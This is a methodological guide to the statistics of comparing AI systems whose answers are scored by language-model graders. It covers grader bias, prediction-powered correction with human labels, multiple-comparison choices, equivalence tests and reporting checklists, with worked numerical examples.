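Suppose A and D are equally good, and people would give both systems A's counts of 2, 5, 11, 9 and 3 for scores 1 to 5. The model grader gives A's answers the same scores people would, but adds a point to 21 of D's 30 answers because they are longer. If people would have scored those 21 answers as two 1s, five 2s, nine 3s and five 4s, D's counts become 0, 2, 7, 13 and 8, as in the four-system example. The test would therefore give the same p-value of 0.010 for A against D whether D were better or only wordier.

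As under the fourth view, the harmful errors are those that differ from system to system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a possible example. Three human raters, who did not know which model had produced each submission, rescored a sample that a model grader had already scored. The grader scored submissions made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and those made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

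A bias of that kind is hard to see in a small evaluation, but in a large one it will reliably produce a significant difference between the systems. The table assumes two equally good systems, a grader that adds an average of 0.2 points to one system's scores, and a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers per system | Typical p-value | Chance of a false positive at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.44 | 12% |
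| 300 | 0.014 | 69% |
| 3,000 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | nearly 100% |

More answers reduce the noise around the grader's average preference but do not change that preference. Collecting more grader scores, the inexpensive way to regain power under the second view, therefore makes this problem worse.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured such preferences against human votes. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and had five model graders pick the better answer in each. Human voters significantly preferred one system in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the voters on 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 and agreed with the voters on only seven of those.

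Luna rated Anthropic's systems much more highly than Arena voters did, and three of the other four graders favored systems from their own provider. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna did not reliably pick the system the voters preferred in 16 of 23 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the voters less often than Haiku, a smaller model, did. Arena voters are only one group of people, so these figures show how far the graders differ from that group, not how well they judge quality.

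### Checks that use no human labels

A researcher without human labels may repeat the comparison with a grader from another company. Han and Kim found that this helps only when one of the graders is poor. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those were right. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because both graders made the same single mistake. In both cases the researcher sees two graders agree but can't tell how much to trust the agreement.

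Adding votes helps little when graders share their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time on one benchmark with a single vote, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared graders from several companies on seven sets of ordinal scores, and on all seven the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

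A clearer rubric can make graders agree more with each other without bringing them closer to expert raters. In Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the rubric clauses on which five graders disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, this raised Krippendorff's alpha among the graders by 0.069, but their agreement with the expert raters did not detectably change.

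Published figures for a bias are also a poor guide to a new evaluation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders and found almost no preference for longer answers under one pairwise rubric. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to answers and measured a length bias of 0.55 for its weakest grader and about 0.13 for its strongest. Researchers have to measure the bias on their own data because its size depends on the grader, the prompt and how they provoke it.

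### Prediction-powered inference for a mean

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for data where a predictor can score every item but people can label only some. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method uses the human labels to measure the grader's systematic error, so each additional item the model grades reduces the variance without adding bias.

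For the mean score of one system, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{rest}} - \bar f_{\text{lab}}\right)$$

Here Ȳ is the mean human score on the labelled answers, and the two f̄ terms are the grader's mean scores on the unlabelled and the labelled answers. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the grader, to 1, which uses it fully. With λ = 1, the formula is the grader's mean on the unlabelled answers plus the average difference, human score minus grader score, on the labelled ones.

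Suppose a researcher expands the comparison of A and D to 300 answers per system and has people score a random 30 from each.

| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's mean on the 270 unlabelled answers | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Grader's mean on the 30 labelled answers | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Human mean on the same 30 answers | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Corrected mean with λ = 1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Corrected mean with λ = 0.6 | 3.10 | 3.34 |

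On the labelled answers, the grader scores D 0.6 points too high and A 0.1 points too high, so the correction removes most of D's lead.

The best weight, λ, depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the human scores. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.65, a λ of about 0.6 minimizes the variance. The standard error of each corrected mean is then 0.144, compared with 0.183 from the 30 human labels alone. The raw scores give a gap between D and A of about 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.08, which looks conclusive. The corrected gap is 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.64, which includes zero.

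Subtracting 0.6 from all of D's scores and 0.1 from all of A's, then running an ordinary test, does not work. Arawjo explains that this treats the two corrections as known, although each is estimated from 30 labels. In the example, the ordinary standard error of 0.08 would give p = 0.01 for the adjusted gap of 0.21. The true standard error is about 0.22, which gives p = 0.34.

With 15 to 50 labels, the estimated weight is noisy, and using it can do worse than the human labels alone. Arawjo recomputes the weight on 800 resamples of the labelled answers and finds the share in which it is at least 0.5. With n labels, the final weight is n/(n + 20) times the original estimate plus 20/(n + 20) times that share. If 30 labels give an estimate of 0.6 and 70% of resamples reach 0.5, the final weight is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64. The method also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in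 the weight.

### From a mean to Kruskal-Wallis

Rank tests need an extra step. An answer's rank depends on all the other answers, so the rank it has in a labelled subset of 30 is not the rank it has among 300. Arawjo, in what appears to be the first correction of this kind for Kruskal-Wallis, works with the probability of superiority from the third view, which means the same thing in a subset as in the full data. The mean ranks follow from these probabilities:

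$$\bar R_j = \frac{N+1}{2} + \sum_{l \neq j} n_l\left(p_{jl} - \tfrac12\right)$$

where p_jl is that probability for system j over system l. In the four-system example, D's probabilities are 0.686 against A and 0.579 against both B and C. Its mean rank is therefore 60.5 + 30 × (0.186 + 0.079 + 0.079) = 70.8, the same value that the ranks themselves gave. The corrected test has three steps:

1. Estimate all six pairwise probabilities three times: from the human labels, from the grader's scores on the labelled answers, and from its scores on the rest.
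2. Combine the three estimates for each pair with the formula used for a mean, using one weight for all pairs because they share a grader.
3. Combine the six corrected probabilities into one statistic that allows for their uncertainty and overlap, and compare it with a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

The corrected Mann-Whitney test subtracts a half from one pair's corrected probability and divides the result by its standard error. The corrected global test still compares all the systems together, so it can disagree with a corrected pairwise test. Like the ordinary global test, it can't detect systems that beat each other in a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

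Arawjo checked the false-positive rate on simulated scores with several kinds of grader bias and no real differences. On average, the uncorrected Kruskal-Wallis test rejected 15.6% of the time and the corrected version 5.2%. In a harder check, each group's scores came from a different real grader scoring the same items, so every difference was a grader effect. The rates were then 88.7% and 5.6%. The corrected test's rate varied by condition, reaching about 12% in the worst one.

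### A false finding in 860 essays

Arawjo's demonstration uses 860 essays on four topics, written by students in the United States who were learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay on a 1 to 5 scale. Arawjo chose these topics because their mean human scores were almost equal, from 3.06 to 3.15, and a Kruskal-Wallis test on the human scores gives p = 0.47.

Six models from six companies graded every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the averaged grader agreed with the human raters with a weighted kappa of 0.66, a level of agreement beyond chance conventionally called "substantial". Kruskal-Wallis on the grader's scores gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six Mann-Whitney comparisons were significant after Holm correction. These results arose mainly because the graders scored essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays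 on distance learning 0.06 points too low.

Before correction, the global test and the pairwise tests both found a difference, so a researcher who requires a significant global test before comparing pairs would have published the same false finding as one who skips the global test. After correcting for the grader's errors, the Kruskal-Wallis test gave p = 0.31, and no pair was significant.

Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random draws of the 30 labelled essays per topic. The corrected global test was significant in 15 draws, or 5.0%. At least one corrected pair was significant in 11 draws, all of them among the 15. The uncorrected scores don't depend on the draw, so they gave the false finding every time. Their median kappa across the draws was 0.63, so they would often have passed the usual agreement check.

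Arawjo selected topics with no real difference, so the demonstration shows that careful practice can produce a false finding but doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that correcting for the grader's errors is better than ignoring the grader. Testing only the 120 human labels would have produced a false finding in 3.7% of draws, the same rate as requiring both a corrected global test and a corrected pair. Keeping the grader helps by increasing power. In simulations with real differences of 0.3 standard deviations, the corrected Kruskal-Wallis test detected them 89% of the time, compared with 42% for a test of the human labels alone.

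Bias can also hide a real difference. In a second demonstration, on synthetic data, a new prompt improves answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes them shorter. Because the grader rewards length, its scores change by only −0.08 points. After correction with 15 labels per prompt, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A non-significant global test on raw scores is therefore no more trustworthy than a significant one.

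### High agreement does not make raw scores safe

Researchers usually defend a model grader by reporting its agreement with people. In Arawjo's simulations with 5-point scores, false positives were most frequent when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99.

Random error and bias both lower agreement, but bias creates false differences between systems, while random error makes all differences harder to detect, including false ones. Suppose that two graders each add 0.2 points to one of two equal systems, with 300 answers per system and true scores that have a standard deviation of 1. If the first grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3, its scores correlate at 0.96 with the truth and produce a false positive 65% of the time. If the second grader's random error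 has a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is 0.55 and the false positive rate is 27%. The more accurate grader produces more false positives because its lower random error makes the same bias easier to detect. The rate falls again near perfect agreement, because a large bias would noticeably lower agreement. The agreement level at which the rate peaks depends on how much bias Arawjo put into the simulations.

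In Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech ratings, scores estimated from human raters and from language models had a rank correlation of 0.92, but the raters still differed significantly in how they treated comments about different target groups. Overall agreement can't rule out such differences, because it averages over the groups that a researcher wants to compare.

Raw scores are sometimes good enough without correction, as when Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the human conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs. But Han and Kim knew this only because they had the human votes, and a researcher who has collected labels to check the grader may as well use them in the test.

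### How many labels, and which answers

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system and sets a minimum of 15. The gain from the grader depends on ρ, its correlation with the human scores. If people label n of a system's N answers, the corrected analysis is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - n/N\right)}$$

human labels. The essays had a ρ² of 0.42, so 30 labels per topic were worth about 47. Even an unlimited number of graded essays would have raised this only to about 52. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the grader below 0.2, where the gain is close to zero. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues of a related limit. If a grader is no more accurate than the systems it grades, correction can't save more than half of the human labels.

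Small label sets give the tests little power. With 47 effective labels per system, a single pairwise test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.58 standard deviations. After a Bonferroni correction for six pairs, the same chance of detection requires a gap of 0.72, which is as large as D's observed lead over A. The four-system example has only 30 answers per system, so labelling the recommended minimum would mean labelling every answer, and the grader would be unnecessary. Correcting for the grader's errors becomes useful when there are hundreds of graded answers per system.

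The researcher must choose the labelled answers at random within each system, because having people check only the doubtful cases biases the correction. If a grader scores the easy half of a system's answers correctly and the hard half one point too high, its average error is 0.5. Labels from the hard half alone would show an error of 1.0, and the correction would subtract twice as much as it should. In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labelling, the corrected Kruskal-Wallis test rejected true nulls 28.5% of the time in the worst condition, and the corrected Friedman test 59%. When all the systems answer the same questions, people should label every system's answer to each chosen question.

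The labelled answers must also be separate from any the researcher used to improve the grader's prompt, since the grader's errors on those will be unusually small. Perfect agreement on a small labelled set is also a problem, because the formula then treats the grader as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels per system, one where the grader's score is a point too high and one where it is a point too low.

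### Whose judgment is the target

The correction moves the estimate toward the scores the human raters would have given, so the result depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. One grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Larger graders agreed more than smaller ones with the experts, but not with the crowdworkers.

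The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. Their ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. A researcher could find real differences among the 16 systems by correcting toward the experts, but would probably find none by correcting toward the crowdworkers. Both corrections would be statistically valid. Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts could see one another's first scores before revising their own.

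Disagreement among raters also distorts comparisons of model graders with people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that pooling the ratings into one label often makes model graders appear to match or surpass humans, an impression that disappears against a matched human baseline. Arawjo responds to the problem of disagreeing raters that the method needs random labelling but not noise-free raters, and that averaging several raters improves the labels. But averaging can't create a consensus that doesn't exist, so a team whose raters can't agree on what a 4 means should settle that before comparing systems.

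Studies of how a grader behaves, such as whether reversing the rubric changes its scores, need no human target. The grader's scores are the quantity of interest, so the ordinary tests apply to them directly.

### Other ways to correct

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a version of the cumulative-link model from the fourth view. It assumes that humans and the grader respond to the same hidden quality, but that measurable features such as length also shift the grader's version of it. The method estimates each shift and gives a p-value for it, so a researcher can test whether length shifts the grader's scores relative to people's, which prediction-powered inference does not show. The correction relies on the model, so the adjusted scores can still be biased if the grader rewards a feature that the researcher left out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with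 Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's rates of false passes and false failures into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses a different question, whether a model may replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the others, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Passing does not make its raw scores safe for comparing systems, because the model can match people as well as a typical annotator does and still favor one system.

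### Ranking systems without human labels

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when grader scores alone can reveal the true ranking. They assume the grader has the same error rates for every system, so an answer that deserves a 2 has the same chance of getting a 1 whichever system wrote it. Under this assumption, the true ranking can be recovered from pass/fail scores as long as good answers pass more often than bad ones, but with three or more levels it cannot be recovered in general, even with unlimited data.

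A three-level example shows why. Suppose a grader gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 40%, 40% and 20% of system X's answers, and to 50%, 10% and 40% of system Y's. If the grader is always right, the true means are 1.8 for X and 1.9 for Y, so Y is better. If instead it scores half of all true 2s as 1s and makes no other mistakes, then 80% of X's answers deserve a 2 and 20% a 3, for a mean of 2.2. Of Y's answers, 40% deserve a 1, 20% a 2 and 40% a 3, for a mean of 2.0, so X is better. In both cases, the grader's error rates are the same for X and Y, and the observed scores are identical.

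Converting 5-point scores to pass or fail afterwards does not solve this. If 4 or 5 counts as a pass, the chance that the grader passes an answer that deserves it depends on the system's mix of true 4s and 5s, so the error rates may differ between systems. The rubric has to be pass-or-fail from the start, and even then the result assumes equal error rates across systems, which is false when the grader favors one system's style.

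Vossler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis that repeats the ranking under different assumptions about the grader's errors. In some of their tests, this raised the share of intervals that contained the true value by 30%. If the ranking changes with plausible assumptions, only human labels can settle the ranking. They note that some differences between systems are so large that the ranking holds under any reasonable assumption.

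## Where the views part, and how to report the result

The five views lead to different conclusions about the 120 scores in the four-system example, largely because they concern different questions. The table shows what a researcher could conclude about D and A under each view.

| Approach | Result | Conclusion about D and A |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs only after the global test rejects | Kruskal-Wallis p = 0.080 | None, because the researcher never compares them |
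| Correct the pairwise tests, with no global test | p = 0.059 with Bonferroni or Holm, 0.049 with Steel-Dwass | D scores higher if the plan named Steel-Dwass; otherwise the data do not establish it |
| Report effect sizes with intervals | Cliff's delta 0.37, interval 0.09 to 0.60, or about 0 to 0.65 after allowing for six pairs | D probably scores higher, by an amount anywhere from negligible to large |
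| Model the ordinal scores | Odds ratio 3.4, p = 0.010 before correction | Much the same as corrected pairs if the answers are independent; possibly a clear lead for D if all systems answered the same questions |
| Correct for the grader's errors | Impossible without human labels | None about how people would judge the answers |

Only gatekeeping and corrected pairwise tests conflict, because each gives a yes-or-no answer about the same claim. A researcher can report effect sizes with either. The choice between a matched test and a model with random effects depends on how the researcher collected the scores, not on preference.

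### What decides between them

A global test suits a claim about the whole set, such as whether a model's temperature setting matters, while corrected pairwise tests suit a claim about one pair, such as "D is better than A". Researchers can usually tell which they need by drafting the main sentence of the abstract before running any test. If that sentence names a system, a non-significant Kruskal-Wallis result is not a good reason to leave out a pairwise difference that is significant after a valid correction, unless the researcher had committed to gatekeeping.

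The researcher can skip the correction only for a single pair named before seeing the scores. A dated plan shows whether this happened, and without one, readers should assume that the researcher picked the pair because it stood out. A researcher who names A against D in advance can still test the other five pairs, by first testing A against D alone at 5% and, only if that test rejects, testing the others with Holm's method at 5%. If A and D do not differ, a false positive on any pair requires the first test to reject, which happens at most 5% of the time. If they do differ, Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive among the other pairs to 5%.

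People who disagree about corrections often disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose half of the pairs a team tests really differ, and an uncorrected test detects each real difference 80% of the time. Among 100 such pairs, a Bonferroni correction over six tests avoids about two false positives but misses about 12 more real differences, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least five to six times as harmful as a miss. If only one pair in ten really differs, the correction avoids almost four false positives and misses about two more real differences, so it can be worthwhile even if a false positive is less harmful than a miss. A team that compares models of very different sizes is probably closer to the first case, and a team that tests many small prompt changes is probably closer to the second. Teams could settle most arguments about corrections by roughly estimating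 how harmful each error is and what share of pairs really differ.

The last difference is whether the claim is about the grader's scores or human judgment. The first four views are enough for a claim about the scores. To claim that people would prefer D, we need human labels on a random sample of answers, because only with those can we determine whether the grader's scores need correcting, and by how much.

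### Current practice and guidance

Many papers don't give readers the statistics they need to judge such claims. Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to Arawjo, who cites the review *Measuring what Matters* by Bean and colleagues (2025). That figure covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the share may differ for papers that use model graders.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. Arawjo notes that NIST asks evaluators in the draft to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST applied mixed models, which include the ordinal models with random effects, to 22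 language models on three benchmarks. It found that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For those graded by a language model, it proposes that evaluators disclose the grader's version and prompt and how far people checked its scores. It also calls for disclosure of any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer of a tested system.

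Its advice on reading intervals needs care because overlap is not a reliable test of whether two systems differ. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100 and their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to believe that the second is better. That is right for those numbers. In the four-system example, however, the 95% intervals for the mean scores of A (2.80 to 3.60) and D (3.57 to 4.23) overlap, yet the interval for the difference between the means, 0.19 to 1.21, excludes zero. A researcher who compares two systems should report an interval for the difference.

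*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators state their objectives before they run anything, use the same rubric and grader for every system, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends that they record any change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Interpreting results is outside the document's scope, and the Canadian post does not discuss multiple comparisons, so neither helps a researcher who finds a significant pairwise difference when the global test is not significant.

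Guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models (Baltes and colleagues, 2025) ask for "appropriate inferential statistics" and for agreement between model graders and human raters. Arawjo criticizes them for suggesting bootstrap comparisons, which are often unreliable in small samples, and for not explaining how a measured level of agreement should affect the tests. Arawjo's own checklist is the most specific for graded scores. It asks for:

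- the grader's exact version, prompt and settings
- how the researcher sampled answers for human labelling
- how the researcher built and checked the grader, with evidence that none of the study's data went into building it
- how the researcher recruited the raters and combined their ratings, and how well the raters agreed with each other
- the squared correlation between grader and human scores for each system
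- the corrected test, its result and the effective number of human labels, for the global test and for each pair

### What to fix before grading

Most ways of getting a misleading result depend on a choice that the researcher makes after seeing some scores. A short plan, saved with a date before the first grading, removes most of them. It should state:

- the main claim, and the pair it concerns if there is one
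- the global test, if the researcher will use one, and whether the pairwise tests depend on it
- the pairwise test, the correction and the tests that count as one family
- the number of questions, and whether every system answers the same ones
- the number of gradings per answer and how to combine them
- the grader's version and prompt, and what happens to gradings that fail to parse
- the smallest difference that would matter
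- the number of answers that people will label, and how to sample them

The number of questions deserves the most thought, because no later choice can make up for too few. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customers' messages on random sets of 20 messages drawn from 120. In 43% of draws, the prompt with the highest score was not the one that did best across all 120 messages. Properly corrected intervals avoided false claims but ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 messages, they ruled it out in 97%. Each answer was scored right or wrong, which gives less information than a 5-point rubric, so the numbers will differ for rubric scores.

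As a starting point for the number of gradings, Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI graders choosing between close answers. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average, and 15 on the least stable questions, to match the verdict from 50 repeats 95% of the time. Newer graders and clearer differences may need fewer, and a pilot on a few dozen answers will show how often the scores change. Pilot answers should not be part of the final data. A wording change that kept the meaning the same also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested, so a researcher who rewrites the grader's prompt after a disappointing result is in effect running another test.

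### What to report whatever the outcome

A paper should contain the same items whether or not anything is significant:

- the number of answers with each score, for each system
- the global test's statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value
- all pairwise comparisons, with p-values before and after correction
- the name of the correction and the number of tests it covers, including tests on rubric dimensions that the paper does not discuss
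- an effect size for every pair, with an interval widened for the same number of comparisons as the p-values
- the grader's version, prompt and settings, the number of gradings per answer, and how often repeated gradings disagreed
- the human checks, or a statement that there were none
- every departure from the plan

The table of scores matters most because readers can use it to check the rest. If the systems answered the same questions, readers also need the score for each question.

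Listing all the pairs also helps prevent the common mistake of comparing two significance levels instead of testing the difference. In the four-system example, the uncorrected p-value is 0.010 for D against A and 0.14 for B against A. A reader who sees only these two results may conclude that D is better than B, but the test of D against B gives 0.27. The University of Geneva mailing cites a 2011 study that found this mistake in a surprising number of neuroscience papers.

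Unplanned findings are worth reporting under a label such as "exploratory", provided the paper says how many comparisons the researcher looked at and that the reported one stood out only after the results were in. The abstract should not present such a finding as established. "Trend" and "marginally significant" are poor substitutes for "exploratory", because readers often take them to mean that more data would have made the result significant.

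A report of an exploratory finding should also propose a test that could refute it. For A and D, that test would be a single planned comparison on new questions. The observed gap of d = 0.72 is probably too large, as gaps chosen for their size usually are. If the true gap is half that size, a single uncorrected test needs about 120 answers per system to detect it 80% of the time, or fewer if both systems answer the same questions.

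### The same result written three ways

The following versions describe the same scores. The first one hides the global test:

> System D significantly outperformed system A (Mann-Whitney U = 617, p = 0.010).

Every number is correct, but readers will assume that the researcher ran one test. If no systems differed, the chance that at least one of the six pairs would give a p-value this small is about 5%, not 1%. The sentence also makes a claim about performance based only on one grader's scores.

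The second version makes the opposite mistake:

> A Kruskal-Wallis test found no difference between the four systems (p = 0.08), which shows that they perform equally well.

The non-significant p-value does not show that the systems score equally well, because this test would often miss a real difference. Suppose each system's true score proportions were the ones observed, so that 70% of D's answers and 40% of A's would score 4 or 5. With 30 answers per system, Kruskal-Wallis would still fail to reject the null hypothesis in roughly four experiments out of ten.

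An honest version takes a paragraph:

> One model grader scored 30 answers from each of four systems once on a 1 to 5 rubric. Each system answered different questions. The appendix gives the grader's version and prompt and the counts of every score. Before grading, we planned a Kruskal-Wallis test and Mann-Whitney tests of all six pairs with a Bonferroni correction. The global test did not reject the hypothesis that the four systems share one score distribution (H = 6.77, 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.080). The largest pairwise difference was between D and A. In random pairs of their answers, D's scored higher 56% of the time, lower 19% and the same 25% (Cliff's delta 0.37, interval adjusted for six comparisons −0.001 to 0.65). The p-value for this pair was 0.010 before correction and 0.059 after. The other five pairs had uncorrected p-values of 0.14 or more. The data suggest that D scores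 above A but do not establish it, nor do they show that any of the systems are equal. We will test D against A alone on 120 new questions per system. Nobody checked the grader's scores, so these results describe how this grader scores the systems, not how people would judge them.

Readers who favor gatekeeping, corrected pairs or effect sizes can find the numbers they need here. If the researchers had planned to use Steel-Dwass, they would report the difference as significant and should mention how narrowly it passed. If they had no plan, they would have to say in the fourth sentence that they chose the tests after seeing the scores.

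Arawjo gives an example paragraph for reporting the corrected null result on the student essays. It includes the grader's agreement with the raters, the effective number of labels and the corrected tests. But it gives no interval for the largest difference between topics, so readers can't tell how large a difference the analysis could have missed.

### Showing that two systems are about equal

Sometimes the researcher wants to claim equality, for example to justify switching to a cheaper system. That takes an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis, so that the data must rule out a difference that matters:

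1. Choose a margin, the smallest difference that would change a decision, before seeing the scores.
2. Test the hypothesis that the first system is better by at least the margin, at the 5% level.
3. Test the hypothesis that the second system is better by at least the margin, also at 5%.
4. Call the systems equivalent only if both tests reject.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected. Running them is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

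*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* combines an equivalence test with an ordinary test and uses three verdicts. Two graders are separated if the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy excludes zero, at parity if the 90% interval lies within 5 percentage points of zero, and inconclusive otherwise. Of Jev Choice's 27 comparisons with language-model judges, 8 were separated, 8 at parity and 11 inconclusive. An ordinary test alone would have labeled both the parity and inconclusive results "not significant". One comparison for the other decision model was both separated and at parity, which means the difference was probably real but too small to matter by that margin.

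The table applies the same rule to mean scores in the four-system example, with a margin of half a point. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of pairs.

| Pair | Difference in mean score | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 0.7 | 0.19 to 1.21 | 0.28 to 1.12 | Separated |
| B or C over A | 0.4 | −0.14 to 0.94 | −0.05 to 0.85 | Inconclusive |
| D over B or C | 0.3 | −0.20 to 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.72 | Inconclusive |
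| B over C | 0.0 | −0.54 to 0.54 | −0.45 to 0.45 | Parity |

B and C are equivalent only if half a point is a sensible margin. With a margin of a quarter of a point, the result would be inconclusive even though their counts are identical, and a researcher would need about 295 answers per system for an 80% chance of showing that two such systems are equivalent. Researchers who prefer not to average rubric scores can use Cliff's delta instead, which has a 90% interval of −0.23 to 0.23 for B and C. To claim that all four systems are equivalent, a researcher must show that every pair passes the equivalence test, again with no correction for multiple comparisons, and D and A clearly fail.

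The margin is the weak point of any equivalence test, because any two systems count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges that it chose its 5-point margin after seeing the data, and lists the smallest margin at which each comparison would show equivalence. Other researchers should report these smallest margins too, so that readers can apply a margin of their own. For B and C, the smallest margin is 0.45 points.

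Showing that two conditions are equivalent requires an equivalence test, even when the corrected p-value for their difference is 1.0. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) had five Korean literature majors rank 40 sets of three poems, each with one by a human, one by GPT-5.2 with an ordinary prompt, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on poetic form. The guided poems ranked significantly above the ordinary ones. They did not differ significantly from the human poems (p = 1.0 after a Bonferroni correction), but Park and colleagues state that this does not establish equivalence and claim only that guidance narrows the gap. They are right to be cautious, because if the correction covered the three possible pairs, the uncorrected p-value could have been as low as 0.33.
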